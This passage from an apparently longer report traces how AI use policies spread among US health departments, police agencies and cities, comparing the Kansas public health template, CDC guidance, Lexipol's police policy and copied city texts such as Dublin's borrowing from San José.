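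JPHMP Direct's *Ready, Set, AI*, an essay by three of the template's authors, gives a rough rule for how much to write. A short policy built on principles may be enough if staff use public chatbots only for low-risk tasks, but AI that affects access to services needs detailed oversight. The essay also advises against naming specific products because they change quickly. Santa Cruz's policy illustrates the problem with a sample citation of Google Bard.

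The health template is closer to a workbook than the GovAI template, which is a nearly finished policy. A department that followed the health template's advice carefully would rewrite the clauses, so a search for matching text might find nothing.

### What the template borrowed

Lin analysed city AI policies for the template, her co-authors Shelby Rowell and Emma Uridge analysed state ones, and the team also reviewed the research literature. In *Event Recap*, Lin, Uridge and colleagues (2025) mention that they used AI tools for some of this work. The template's 14 reviewers included Leila Doty of San José, whose margin notes appear in the first edition of the GovAI template.

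The sample provision on data privacy bans users from entering personal, sensitive or protected information into generative AI tools, and requires that anything they do enter be "suitable for public release". According to a footnote in the essay, the provision is adapted from an executive order that the mayor of Baltimore issued in March 2024. If this clause turned up in a health department's policy, it could have come from the Kansas template or directly from the Baltimore order. Because the template adapted the order, comparing the department's policy with both texts might show which one it drew on.

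A grammatical slip in the fact-checking clause would be better evidence of copying. The list of what users should eliminate, "instances of bias, offensive, inaccurate or harmful material", mixes a noun with three adjectives. However, the slip may have come from a policy older than the template.

### The search for an adopter

No one has yet matched a health department's policy to the template's text. The evidence that the template has spread consists of webinars, recommendations and statements by the people who wrote it.

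The Kansas Health Institute promoted the template energetically. It built a chatbot that answers questions about the template, and its *Social Media Toolkit* gave partners ready-made posts. *AI Webinar Series* (Tamrat and Ross, 2025) describes two webinars that the National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO) hosted in mid-2025. One aim of the second was for participants to apply the template to their own policies. Rowell told ASTHO that the institute and Wichita State had held more than 90 trainings in three years, for just over 9,000 people, but that count covers AI training in general and goes back to before the template existed.

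Guam is the most promising place to look for the template's influence. The institute helped the territory's Department of Public Health and Social Services develop an AI policy. A team from the department co-led the work with the institute, and a survey of department staff shaped several sections. Based on Lin's account, the template very likely had some influence on the policy, but the account does not establish which clauses Guam used or whether the policy has taken effect.

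Text also travelled in the other direction. Colorado's association of local public health officials asked the institute for a template that would suit both large urban departments and rural ones with one or two employees. Rowell said the new text draws on the 2025 template and on the work with Guam. A Colorado county could therefore adopt a clause that began in Guam even if nobody in the county had seen Guam's policy.

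Philadelphia's health department presented at the NACCHO webinars alongside the people who wrote the template. This shows that they were in contact, but not that Philadelphia used the text.

NKY Health, a health department in northern Kentucky, has an online *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Policy* that covers many of the same topics as the template, including staff review of output, training and human oversight, but in different words. The template "prohibits the full automation of decisions without human review", especially decisions about who qualifies for services or benefits. The closest sentence in NKY Health's policy says that AI tools should not "make decisions directly impacting patient care without human oversight". Excluding the placeholder for the organisation's name, the two sentences share 4 of 31 distinct words (a Jaccard similarity of 0.13) and no three-word sequence.

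The template and NKY Health's policy also differ in substance. The template's rule would prohibit software from deciding whether a family qualifies for a nutrition programme, whereas under NKY Health's policy only the general duty to review AI output would apply.

The definitions of AI also suggest different sources. The template defines AI as the science and engineering of machines that simulate human intelligence. NKY Health's examples of AI tasks (visual perception, speech recognition, decision-making and translation) match a widely quoted Oxford dictionary entry. The department quite likely wrote its policy without the template. The date of the first revision is still "m/d/yyyy", so the page may be a draft, in which case NKY Health is not yet an adopter.

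An AI manual from the Ashland County Health Department (2026) in Ohio offers weak evidence of a connection to the Kansas template. One of its five governance principles is environmental stewardship, under which the department recognises AI's environmental impact and will consider sustainability when it evaluates products. The Kansas template has a section on this, while none of the GovAI template's eight principles mentions the environment. But the shared idea is only a sentence long, and the manual's drafter could have found it in many places.

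### The CDC's own guide

In 2026 the CDC published its own advice for state, tribal, local and territorial agencies, *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health*. The document sets out six principles adapted from the CDC's internal guidance and describes them as "not requirements" for other agencies. It then lists five steps: engage leaders, get secure tools, write a policy, train staff and monitor use. For the policy step, it refers readers to the Kansas template and its own principles as examples.

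| | Kansas template | CDC guide |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Sample clauses with advice | Principles and steps |
| Non-public data | Barred from generative AI tools in the sample clause | Allowed in approved enterprise tools after review |
| Bias | One of six main topics | Not mentioned |
| Community involvement | One of six main topics | Not a principle; agencies disclose their use of AI |
| Scientific integrity | Covered by fact-checking | A separate principle |

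The CDC's recommendation carries weight with health officials, but the CDC paid for the template, so the recommendation is not an independent judgement of quality. The CDC's guide does not mention bias. A team that had started work under President Biden released the template eight days after President Trump took office, and the template asks departments to consider their commitment to equity. By 2026 the administration was hostile to equity programmes, which may explain why the CDC left bias out of its guide. The CDC still recommends a template that covers the subject, so a department that reads only the guide will get a noticeably different list of concerns from one that follows the link to the template.

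The guide also lists warning signs that an agency is not ready for generative AI, such as no clear governance structure, no training or too few people to check the output. Many local departments were not ready by this standard when they started using it.

### Surveys of health departments, 2024 to 2026

Very few local health departments were using AI when the Kansas team began its work. NACCHO's *2024 Public Health Informatics Profile Highlights Need for Increased Investments* (2024) reports a survey conducted in January and February 2024 with a nationally representative random sample of 1,200 departments, 43 percent of which responded. Five percent were using AI, most often to write communication materials. Among large departments, 24 percent used AI or planned to within a year, compared with 5 percent of small ones, though these figures are now out of date.

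The best recent numbers come from a 26-question survey that a task force of Ohio's health commissioners ran in February 2026, described in *AI Adoption in Ohio's Local Health Districts* (Schott and Warner, 2026). Of the state's 111 local health districts, 54 responded.

| Ohio districts that responded | Share |
|---|---|
| Know of AI use in the district | 83% |
| Do not permit AI tools for sensitive or protected data | 93% |
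| Have a written AI policy | 28% |
| Have no formal IT or legal approval for AI use | 48% |
| Have had no formal AI training | 65% |
| Have no clear person who decides on AI | 33% |

The rise from 5 to 83 percent is too large to be an artefact, but the two figures are not directly comparable. NACCHO sampled the whole country and asked about AI and machine learning, whereas the Ohio survey covered one state and counted any known use, which might mean one employee using a free chatbot. Districts interested in AI may also have been more likely to respond. If none of the 57 districts that did not respond had a policy, the share of all districts with one would be about 14 percent.

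Only 28 percent of districts have a written AI policy, but 93 percent bar sensitive data from AI tools. At least 35 districts must therefore have this rule somewhere else, perhaps in a general privacy policy or a manager's instructions. This is almost the reverse of decoupling, since many districts seem to have the most important rule without the formal document. Counting policies thus understates how much these districts restrict AI, although these figures don't show whether employees follow the rule.

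Small districts were further behind. Only 25 percent of those serving 50,000 people or fewer had formal AI training. The Kansas template had been public and free for a year by then, so a lack of available text can't fully explain why so few districts had a policy. Schott and Warner report that the task force has since held three training sessions, with over 450 attendees, and is developing an Ohio-specific policy template.

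State health agencies show almost the reverse pattern. ASTHO's *The State of AI in Public Health* (2026) reports that 28 of 44 state and territorial agencies had an AI policy, while about a third were not using AI at all. Of those 28, 23 came under a statewide policy rather than one they had written themselves. The most common complaint was a lack of established guidance on using AI in public health (64 percent), ahead of staff skills (55 percent) and resources (39 percent). A general state policy evidently doesn't give health officials the guidance they need.

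### What a city template may lack

The template's obvious gap is health privacy law. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts how health care providers and insurers handle identifiable patient information. Before a company handles that information for a provider, the two must sign a contract called a business associate agreement. The Network for Public Health Law's *Generative AI and Health Departments* (2025) explains how these rules apply to chatbots. If a nurse pastes a patient's record into a public chatbot and the company uses it for training without the patient's authorisation, that probably violates HIPAA. Using the chatbot to analyse patient data without a business associate agreement would also be a violation.

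Many health departments are "hybrid entities", meaning HIPAA covers only some of their units. It may cover a county's vaccination clinic but not its restaurant inspectors. A city policy that bars everyone from entering confidential data into chatbots is safe, but it doesn't help the clinic work out when it could lawfully use a secure tool.

The Kansas sample clause has the same limitation, because it requires all data entered into AI systems to be fit for public release. Read literally, it would stop a clinic from using patient data even in a secure system under a proper agreement. NKY Health's policy is more useful because it allows patient information if the vendor has signed a business associate agreement and the system has encryption, access controls and audit logs.

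State laws require doctors and laboratories to report certain infections, so a health department holds the names and diagnoses of people who were never its patients. During an outbreak, it also interviews them about whom they met. HIPAA may not cover the unit that keeps these notes, though state confidentiality laws usually do. NKY Health's policy defines protected health information as information from a medical record created, used or disclosed while providing health care. A list of an infected person's dinner guests probably falls outside that definition, so the policy's stricter rules on encryption and audit logs might not apply to it. The general ban on entering confidential documents should still cover the list.

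Even without names, an age, a sex and a rare diagnosis can identify someone in a county of 5,000 people. A health department's policy should probably set a minimum group size for any data that staff enter into AI tools, but none of the sample clauses in the launch slides sets one.

Health departments also write directly to the public, often in several languages, and a mistake in an advisory can hurt people. The Kansas template addresses this in its story about bias, where AI produces nutrition advice that is too generic for the communities it is meant to serve. The suggested remedies include feedback from those communities and more specific prompts. Lin told ASTHO that bilingual community members should check AI translations. The story deals with routine material, though, and an outbreak notice may have to go out within hours, so a department needs to decide beforehand who may approve an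 AI translation at night.

Some health departments can use their local government's AI policy instead of writing their own. At the request of its board of health, Toronto Public Health (2025) reviewed the city's new guidance on generative AI and confirmed that the guidance matched best practices from provincial and other bodies. An American department inside a county government could review the county's guidance in the same way and add a page on HIPAA and disease reports. This would be less work than writing a full policy and would avoid giving staff two sets of rules.

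### After the grant

The five-year grant should end in late 2027 unless the CDC extends it. The template will remain usable, since anyone can keep a copy. The help that comes with it is less secure because it depends on continued funding for the trainers, the staff who worked with Guam and the upkeep of the chatbot. Losing that help could be serious for a small department, because many of the sample clauses commit the department to procedures it still has to design.

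Healthworks, the nonprofit arm of the Kansas Hospital Association, funded Kansas Health Institute's *AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals and Companion Guide*, which builds on the CDC-funded project. The hospital template is much closer to a finished policy than the one for health departments. It has 19 core sections with checkboxes and blanks, five optional modules for uses such as radiology, and fields for rural problems such as staff shortages and limited broadband. According to *Where AI Fits in Healthcare* (Rowell and Lin, 2026), hospitals can change the template's appendices, which include contacts and a register of AI uses, without revising the whole policy.

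Many small health departments would benefit from the same design, but hospitals had a sponsor willing to pay for it. Colorado's new template may fill the gap there. Elsewhere, state associations like Ohio's are probably in the best position to keep a template current, because they know their state's law and would exist without this grant.

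## Police policies supplied by a private company and by insurers

Shared text is easier to trace in policing than in public health because some police departments' AI policies have the name of their supplier, Lexipol, on every page. Lexipol is a Texas company that sells policy manuals to police, sheriffs and fire services. Bruce Praet and Gordon Graham, both former police officers with law degrees, founded it in 2003 with a business executive. The private equity firm GTCR has owned it since 2021, according to *Lexipol LLC*, a profile by the Quaker campaign group AFSC.

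Eagly and Schwartz (2018), in *Lexipol: The Privatization of Police Policymaking*, asked California's 200 largest police and sheriff's departments for their manuals and for information about their dealings with Lexipol. Of the 200, 174 subscribed or received the service through an insurer, and 166 of those had adopted a Lexipol manual. By 2017, the company had 3,000 customers in 35 states. *Lexipol's Fight Against Police Reform* (Eagly and Schwartz, 2022) puts the company's share at over one-fifth of American law enforcement agencies.

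### How a department gets its manual

Lexipol keeps a master manual based on federal standards and adapts it for each state. A new subscriber fills in a questionnaire about local terms, such as whether it has "officers" or "deputies", and Lexipol's staff spend 10 to 15 hours adjusting the text. The department receives a draft that labels each policy as required by law, best practice or discretionary. It can accept, edit or reject each one before the chief issues the manual as the department's own. When laws or court decisions change, Lexipol sends revised policies, which the department can add to its manual with a click.

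The price depends on the number of officers. Eagly and Schwartz found that a California sheriff's office with 50 deputies paid $8,600 for the first year. Simi Valley's police, with 127 officers, received a quote of $15,150 for the first year and $13,250 for continuing updates and daily two-minute training exercises.

### The generative AI policy of 2024

Lexipol's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2024) is a master policy for the fictional "Anytown Police Department". It does not apply to AI built into facial recognition, voice recognition or redaction software, so it leaves out some of the most disputed police uses of AI.

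The chief must approve every generative AI system, its uses and its users. An AI coordinator has 13 duties, including keeping an inventory, auditing each system and writing fact-checking procedures. The coordinator also prepares for the release of AI-related records under *Brady*, the Supreme Court ruling that requires prosecutors to disclose evidence favourable to the defence. Officers must treat AI output as a draft and review it. They may not use it to "rationalize a law enforcement decision" or rely on it alone to analyse the facts or law of an investigation. They may not put work data into public AI tools that the chief has not approved.

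Under Lexipol's policy, the coordinator judges each system by seven characteristics, from validity and reliability to fairness. These match the characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's framework, in the same order, although the policy never mentions NIST. A police chief can therefore adopt NIST's criteria by accepting Lexipol's text, without having read the framework.

Lexipol labeled every section "Best Practice", so it did not present any of the policy as a legal requirement. A page of guidance, which the department should delete before issuing the policy, recommends keeping two sections as written: the list of prohibitions and the section on the AI coordinator. Under the guidance, a department may add prohibitions, but should change the coordinator's duties only after advice from lawyers and technology staff.

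### What four departments changed

The table compares the master policy with four police texts. The first three have Lexipol's copyright line on their pages, but Milwaukee's does not.

| Part of the master | Fargo | San Diego college police (draft) | Bozeman | Milwaukee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy number (350) | 345 | 343 | 346 | 682 |
| Definition of generative AI | Kept | Kept | Replaced | Replaced |
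| AI coordinator | Kept, post named | Cut | Cut, one duty reassigned | Most duties kept, committee added |
| Steps for checking output | Kept, made mandatory | Kept | Rewritten | Kept, with additions |
| Prohibitions | Kept | Kept | Kept, one added | Kept, two added |
| Training topics | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Fargo Police Department's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, issued on August 12, 2025, is the closest copy among the adopted policies. Many of its edits are purely local. The department changed "Records Head" to "Records Manager", replaced a general reference to state records laws with "the North Dakota Open Records Law", and added Fargo's policy numbers to cross-references. It also made the commander of its Professional Standards Division the AI coordinator, so someone is responsible for all 13 duties.

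Under Lexipol's text, officers "should" verify facts, look for bias and disclose that they used AI. Fargo changed "should" to "shall", which makes these steps mandatory. Praet has warned departments against using "shall" unnecessarily, because a plaintiff's lawyer can point to it to show that an officer broke the rules.

Another of Fargo's edits lets officers use public AI tools without approval for general drafting that involves no confidential or personal information. This conflicts with Lexipol's ban on putting any work-related data into unapproved public tools, which the department kept. An officer who pastes a draft newsletter into a free chatbot seems to follow the first rule but break the second. The sentence Fargo added ends in a comma, so the edit may be unfinished.

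San Diego Community College District PD's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) is marked as a draft, so it does not show that the district has adopted the policy. Almost every sentence comes from Lexipol. The main change was deleting the AI coordinator, along with the inventory, the audits and the *Brady* procedures. However, the training section still says that "the AI coordinator" should make sure officers receive training.

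Bozeman Police Department's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), which is not marked as a draft, has the same mistake. Any department that deletes the coordinator from Lexipol's master but forgets the training section will end up with the same sentence, so the match doesn't show that one department copied the other.

Bozeman rewrote about half of the policy. The new passages probably came from a policy for all city staff, because they mention "City employment" and switch between "employee" and "members", Lexipol's term. They require officers to use department accounts so that the city can retain the records. Bozeman also bars trainees from using generative AI for work.

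Some of Bozeman's additions fit police work badly. One is that personal information "must never be shared with Generative AI", but the next paragraph, adapted from Lexipol, provides for agreements with vendors when a system needs protected information. The policy also names Draft One, which drafts police reports from body-camera audio, as an example of generative AI, and nearly all police reports contain personal information. Any document made with generative AI must also end with a statement that it matches the officer's recollection of events and that the officer is willing to testify, which makes sense for an incident report but not for a press release.

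All four departments kept Lexipol's two prohibitions almost word for word. The prohibitions may also have spread beyond the police. Sacramento has citywide bans on relying on AI alone in police investigations and on putting work data into unapproved chatbots. These probably came from Lexipol's text, perhaps through the city's police department, since someone drafting rules for a whole city would have little reason to invent one about investigations.

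### What the copyright line shows

Lexipol's copyright line makes these the most direct cases of near-identical AI policies, at least for Fargo and the San Diego draft, because it identifies the source without a similarity score. But the line doesn't reliably show who wrote the text. Eagly and Schwartz found that it appears even on pages where a department has added its own material. Bozeman's statement about testifying, for example, is on a page marked as Lexipol's copyright, though Lexipol's master text has nothing like it. The date in the line can also be misleading. Fargo's copy is dated September 2025, a month after the department issued the policy.

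A policy without the line may still contain Lexipol's text. Milwaukee Police Department's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats, with only small changes, most of the coordinator's duties, all seven characteristics, the privacy section and the training list. It nevertheless looks like a local document, because it has its own numbering and format and cites standard 6.1.2 of WILEAG, Wisconsin's accreditation body for police, which checks departments against a list of professional standards.

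Milwaukee could have gotten the wording from Lexipol as a subscriber or from another department's published policy. Eight of the California departments that Eagly and Schwartz studied kept their own manuals, which had no copyright line, and used Lexipol's service for reference.

Milwaukee's police department added several requirements to Lexipol's template. A committee must meet regularly, the risk manager must review each system's legality, and a person must verify AI information before officers act on it. Officers may not use generative AI to categorise people by race or religion. Audits must ensure that the data used to train each system is "representative of the Milwaukee population". This will be hard to check, and may be impossible, because vendors of large language models rarely let customers inspect their training data. The department also dropped Lexipol's provisions on outside audits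 and *Brady* records.

The police department in Montgomery County, Maryland, is a better example of a department that did without Lexipol. Its two-page bulletin of best practices, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (March 2024), still relies on others' work, but it follows recommendations from the county government's own technology office.

### Who writes the rules, and for what purpose

Since the 1960s, many scholars have wanted police departments to adopt detailed policies that limit officers' discretion, and to publish drafts for comment first. Eagly and Schwartz argue that Lexipol departs from both ideas.

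They object first to the purpose of the policies, which Lexipol sells mainly as protection against lawsuits. Its marketing claimed, for example, that Oregon departments that fully adopted its manual had 45 percent fewer litigated claims, but the company gave Eagly and Schwartz no data to support such figures. Avoiding lawsuits can conflict with restraining officers. When police organisations proposed use-of-force rules stricter than the Supreme Court's minimum, Praet advised against adopting them. He told The Appeal, a criminal justice news site, that departments should not be more restrictive than the standard that officers have learned from the Court. The 2022 article described Lexipol as one of the most powerful voices against reform of use-of-force rules.

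The other objection is to how the policies were drafted. Lexipol did not publish its drafters' names or credentials, and Praet acknowledged in a deposition that the company had no designated expert for each topic. None of the California departments produced any material from Lexipol that explained the evidence for a policy or described alternatives. Residents had no formal part in the drafting. In Camden County, New Jersey, by contrast, the police posted a draft policy on body cameras, held public forums and changed the draft in response.

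Copyright makes the problem worse, because departments have traditionally learned from one another by sharing policies. Lexipol claims to own even the versions that a department has amended, and says other departments must pay to use them. San Francisco's sheriff ended a contract with the company over this.

Eagly and Schwartz did not compare the quality of Lexipol's policies with that of locally written ones, and they note that critics have made some of the same complaints about departments that write their own.

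The objection about purpose applies less well to the AI policy. Eagly and Schwartz worried that Lexipol would stay close to the legal minimum where courts had set one, but in 2024 there was very little law on police use of generative AI, and the coordinator's duties go well beyond what that law required. The objection about process is more convincing. The guidance with the AI policy explains its general aims, but it names no drafters, cites no studies and offers a ban on generative AI as the only alternative. The Fargo, Bozeman and San Diego texts do not mention public consultation. Milwaukee promises to explain its systems and hear feedback at public presentations, but only "as requested", and its policy is already in force.

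### Lexipol's reply

Lexipol's *Detailed Response to Indiana Law Journal* answers the 2022 article point by point. The company says it strengthened its rules on de-escalation and on officers' duty to intervene after George Floyd's murder in 2020, and published a guide to involving residents in policy. It also denies being a policymaker. Under its contract, the department must review and customise every policy, and the chief is the "policy maker".

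In the standard contract that Eagly and Schwartz examined, Lexipol disclaims all liability, so the town has to answer for any policy that turns out to be unlawful. Chiefs therefore have good reason to read the text closely, but many departments subscribe because they lack the time to do so.

Lexipol's best evidence that departments edit its manual is its report that customers modify an average of 21 percent of the sections, or more than 400 of about 2,000. The company does not say what counts as a modification, so renaming the "Records Head" and changing "should" to "shall" could both count, though only the second changes what officers must do.

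The two sides also disagree about updates. Eagly and Schwartz quote notices in which Lexipol warned that accepting an update would erase a department's own changes to that section. Lexipol replies that departments can easily keep them and that it sends instructions for doing so. The accounts may differ because the software has improved since 2018, or because departments have to follow the instructions carefully. Bozeman has the most to lose of the departments compared here, since an update to the section on using AI could replace a page of the city's own rules.

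Updates can add new legal duties quickly, but a department's other documents may not agree with them. California now requires police reports written with AI to identify the program, and the officer must sign to confirm the facts. El Segundo Police Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Police Reports* (2026), a training bulletin, quotes this rule under the heading "Lexipol policy statements". The quoted text includes a disclosure that names Centerline AI as the department's approved software. The bulletin later states that approved tools "must not generate independent narrative content", which leaves it unclear whether Centerline AI may draft a report.

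### The case for a supplier

The main argument for Lexipol is that small departments would otherwise have an outdated manual or none. In Eagly and Schwartz's California sample, 95 percent of agencies with fewer than 100 officers subscribed, compared with 20 percent of those with 1,000 or more. In a sales pitch to one department, Lexipol said that small and mid-sized agencies usually assign an officer to the manual, who may spend 50 to 80 percent of their time on it. Even half an officer's salary would be far more than the cost of the subscriptions described above. Eagly and Schwartz accept that the service is valuable to small agencies.

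The argument is stronger for AI because the subject is new and changes quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* argues that the more than 18,000 US law enforcement agencies lack the expertise or resources to assess AI products and decide what policies they need.

Going without a policy also causes problems. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) describes a meeting of leaders from 13 agencies, mostly on the West Coast, which Microsoft hosted and helped to fund. It reports that 83 percent of the agencies had formally deployed an AI tool and 44 percent had trained nobody. (These can't be shares of 13, but they fit 18 respondents, so some agencies probably sent more than one person.) One participant described a sheriff's communications officer whose AI-generated material became public through a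 records request. The officer had done nothing wrong, but the office had no policy to cite when people asked questions, and even an unedited Lexipol policy would have helped.

Departments can also get policies from sources other than Lexipol. Future Policing Institute's *A Model Policy for Policing's Use of Generative AI* is free and comes as a Word file that departments can edit. The San Diego Commission on Police Practices' *Policy Standing Committee Agenda* (2025) included the institute's model in the papers for a public meeting, where residents could comment. This is closer to the open process that Eagly and Schwartz recommend, and a department of any size could do the same.

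A department's choice of supplier can affect what its officers may do. Daigle Law Group also supplies police policies, and its *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Patrol Officers* (2024) argues for banning text-based AI from case reports because the investigating officer must be the original author. Lexipol's master policy lets the chief approve this use. Two chiefs who each accept their supplier's text unchanged will have opposite rules on report writing, perhaps without either having considered the question.

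### The insurers' route

Insurers have helped spread Lexipol's manual. Eagly and Schwartz found that some insurers either lower premiums for cities that contract with Lexipol or pay for the subscription themselves. One California insurance pool gives more than 100 law enforcement agencies access as a benefit of membership. The pool has also warned its members about sample policies, complaining that too often a drafter "simply takes the policy, changes the names and titles".

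In New Jersey, the Municipal Excess Liability Joint Insurance Fund (MEL) offers its own sample policies. Most of the state's towns belong to joint insurance funds, through which local governments pool their money and insure one another, and the MEL covers large claims for 19 of these funds. It has more than 600 members, according to its annual report (MEL JIF, 2025). Each member appoints a commissioner to its local fund (Grubb, 2020, *The Power of Collaboration*), so the towns have some control over the insurer that advises them.

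The MEL Safety Institute, the fund's training arm, addressed AI in *Artificial Intelligence Risk & Mitigation Considerations*, which dates from about April 2024. It points out that officers can probably use generative AI on their own devices even if their department has not approved any. It recommends that chiefs read a sample policy and a risk worksheet, then form a working group to write a policy for their own agency. This process requires more thought than adopting a finished text, but a department with a dozen officers may struggle to form a working group.

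By March 2026, the sample AI policy was in an online library, the Accreditation Plus Portal. MEL Safety Institute's *Strengthening Policy and Awareness in a Heightened Global Threat Environment* (2026) urged chiefs to review it along with ten other policies and decide whether they needed it. The bulletin was prompted by conflict in the Middle East and treats AI mainly as a cybersecurity risk. It says the sample covers "essential actions that are not required for accreditation". The institute's *Employment Practices & Litigation* (2026), another bulletin, says the portal's policies in general "meet and exceed" accreditation requirements. New Jersey chiefs who want accreditation therefore have a reason to use the portal, but not to adopt the AI policy in particular.

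The MEL Safety Institute revises its sample policies, as Lexipol does. In September 2026, it asked chiefs to compare their rules on licence-plate readers with a new version (*ALPR New Sample Policy Supports Responsible Use Compliance*, 2026). Chiefs have to make that comparison themselves, as cities do when the GovAI template changes.

None of these bulletins makes premiums or cover depend on adopting the AI policy. The MEL does use discounts to encourage other behaviour, and according to Grubb, towns pay less for each member of their governing body who completes risk management training. A local fund could have a condition on AI in its own rules, but there is no sign of one in the public material. The bulletins also give no figure for how many departments have adopted the sample.

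The pressure on New Jersey's police is therefore mostly normative, like the CDC's advice to health departments, though it comes from the organisation that pays a town's claims. The institute's law enforcement team made 190 visits to police chiefs in the year covered by the annual report, so a chief may well have to discuss the subject in person.

Cyber insurance could make this pressure coercive. MEL JIF reports that cyber premiums rose 585 percent in five years and that organisations without strong controls struggle to buy any cover. If insurers begin to count an AI policy among those controls, a town might have to adopt one to stay insured.

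## Copying from neighbours, associations and chatbots

A government without a supplier like Lexipol can copy one of the many AI policies that other governments publish. Southern City (2024), the magazine of the North Carolina League of Municipalities, reported that email lists were "beginning to circulate draft policies". A clerk or IT director can edit one of these drafts or a policy found through a web search.

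### Where drafters find a text

Associations make existing policies easier to find. In November 2024, the Association of Washington Cities (2024) pointed its members to a National League of Cities dashboard of city AI policies, which then covered only a handful of cities, including Seattle. The league also hosts a copy of the City of Seattle's interim policy, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and NIGP, an association of procurement officials, keeps the same memo in its shared library. Practical Law's *State and Local Government Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Policies* (2024), a digest on the municipal lawyers' association's website, covers Boston's and Seattle's rules.

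MRSC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies and Resources for Local Governments*, a page from a Washington State organisation that advises local governments, lists examples from a dozen local bodies in the state and only two cities elsewhere, Boston and San José. A few early policies therefore recur across collections, and two late adopters could resemble each other because both started from Seattle's text.

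Some associations write new guidance from the same examples. *Generative AI Policy Guidance Document for Local Governments* (2024), from Centralina, a regional council in North Carolina, sets out the components shared by its case-study cities' policies and adds a sample policy. Odelberg's Michigan handbook, *Artificial Intelligence Handbook for Local Government*, draws on recommendations from more than 15 city, state and national governments. Other associations teach from a single case, as the Massachusetts Municipal Association does in *Developing an AI Policy* (2026), a webinar about the town of Nantucket.

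Some local governments openly name the policies they borrow from. According to The Journal's *City of Cortez adopts AI policy*, the eight-page policy that Cortez, Colorado, adopted in 2026 builds on policies from Boulder County, San José, Boston, Seattle and Washington State. In May 2026, the mayor of Homer, Alaska, proposed rules on AI for the city council and its advisory boards. *Memorandum CC-26-097* (Lord, 2026) attaches the policy that the city of North Pole had adopted less than three weeks earlier, and mentions a news story about public records there as a reminder that the public may be able to request officials' prompts. This is closer to learning than most of the borrowing described here, because Homer's mayor considered what had happened in North Pole as well as the text of its policy.

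### San José's guidelines in Ohio

In June 2025, the city manager of Dublin, Ohio, issued the City of Dublin's *Generative AI Guidance Policy* (2025). Much of it comes from the City of San José's *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines* (2023), which are rules for staff and separate from the GovAI Coalition's template. Dublin credits no source, so the link is an inference, but a very safe one. Both documents list the same six principles in the same order. They also contain an identical 35-word sentence about using ChatGPT to draft a council memorandum and the same awkward instruction to "ensure removing any potential private information before publishing".

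Dublin used an old edition of San José's guidelines, which San José had revised in April 2025, two months before Dublin's order. The City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) dropped a sentence saying that the city has no agreements with the makers of common AI tools, because San José had begun issuing ChatGPT licences to staff. Dublin's order includes a lightly edited version of that sentence. It also tells users to "verify" the copyright of generated content, as San José's 2023 edition did, while the 2025 edition says "check". Sacramento and Culver City likewise used an edition of the GovAI template that the coalition had replaced.

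Some of Dublin's edits change what employees must do. If a use of AI could affect people's rights or access to services, San José wants several users to review the output, while Dublin requires review by its lawyers and the city manager. Dublin also added a section on procurement. It left out San José's detailed citation rules, the form on which staff record their use of AI, and the requirement to create a separate account for city work.

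The cuts left gaps in Dublin's order. Dublin tells employees to match their caution to the "risk level" of a task, but it deleted San José's risk levels. The order also applies to tools that "meet the definition" of generative AI, but it doesn't define the term. This wording resembles the opening of the City of Seattle's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy*, which later defines it.

Another possible leftover is the "Department of Innovation & Technology", which departments must consult before adding their own rules. The office responsible for the order is the Division of Information Technology. The department's name may come from a third government's policy, since San José's guidelines do not mention it, or it may be another name for Dublin's office.

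### What Olympia credited and what it didn't

In 2023, Washington State's technology agency, WaTech, published interim guidelines on generative AI for state agencies. The *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) of Olympia, the state capital, lists them as a reference and ends by acknowledging that they influenced the city's own rules.

When Olympia adapted the state's AI guidelines, it changed "should" to "must" in the instruction that staff review and fact-check AI content. The state also wants staff to label AI-generated content with the model, the exact prompt and the reviewer's name, according to RANGE Media's *Washington cities’ AI policies play catch-up as officials embrace new tech*. Olympia dropped this part and has no labelling rule, even though its policy commits the city to using AI "transparently".

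Olympia's acknowledgement is incomplete, because the policy also contains sentences from Seattle's policy of November 2023. Both cities value "public service innovation to meet our residents' needs", and both promise to evaluate AI systems "through an equity lens" for harms from "data, human, or algorithmic bias". Seattle promises this only "to the extent possible". Olympia left out those words, so its promise is stronger, perhaps by accident. Their sentences on acquiring free software are also nearly the same. Seattle is the obvious source, though Olympia could have copied another government that had copied Seattle.

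The state guidelines credit Seattle's earlier interim policy, so some of Seattle's ideas could have reached Olympia twice, once through the state and once directly from the city.

### The California counties and Sonoma

The California State Association of Counties' *Artificial Intelligence Guiding Principles* (2024) is a four-page framework from which counties can develop their own policies. It names no sources, but some of its wording is older. The aim of making services "better, more just, and more efficient" also appears in San José's guidelines. Its reason for labelling AI content, "transparent authorship and responsible content evaluation", is the same as in Washington State's. (Dublin, incidentally, cut "more just" from its copy.)

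Six months later, Sonoma County's Board of Supervisors approved its *Administrative Policy 9-6 Information Technology Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024). Its scope clause shares 26 consecutive words with the association's, covering contractors and other third parties who use AI for the county. The two documents also share a sentence calling for AI systems to be explainable to the people who use them and the people they affect. The association follows that sentence with a promise to keep plain explanations available, which Sonoma left out.

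The closing summary of Sonoma's policy comes from San José's guidelines. Both say that AI lets people "work better, faster, and smarter", then list the same four rules in the same order. Sonoma added a fifth, which is to consult the county's security officer and lawyers before introducing new AI tools. The fourth rule is to return to the document often because guidance changes rapidly. That made more sense in San José, which told staff to check its guidelines every quarter, than in Sonoma, which promises to review its policy at least once a year.

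Sonoma's policy, unlike Dublin's, has an acknowledgements section, which credits principles published by OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, two NIST publications, the research firm Gartner, and material that ChatGPT generated and county staff reviewed. It does not mention the counties' association, San José or Washington State, although Sonoma's definition of generative AI closely resembles Washington's. Anyone relying on the acknowledgements would trace the policy mainly to technology companies and miss the state and local governments. ChatGPT could conceivably have supplied some of San José's wording, but a passage this long, with its rules in the same order, much more likely came from San José's document or a copy of it.

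Sonoma went further than the association, which wants humans to oversee decisions made with AI. It bars AI from any decision that might rule out an option, such as narrowing down job applicants or vendors' proposals.

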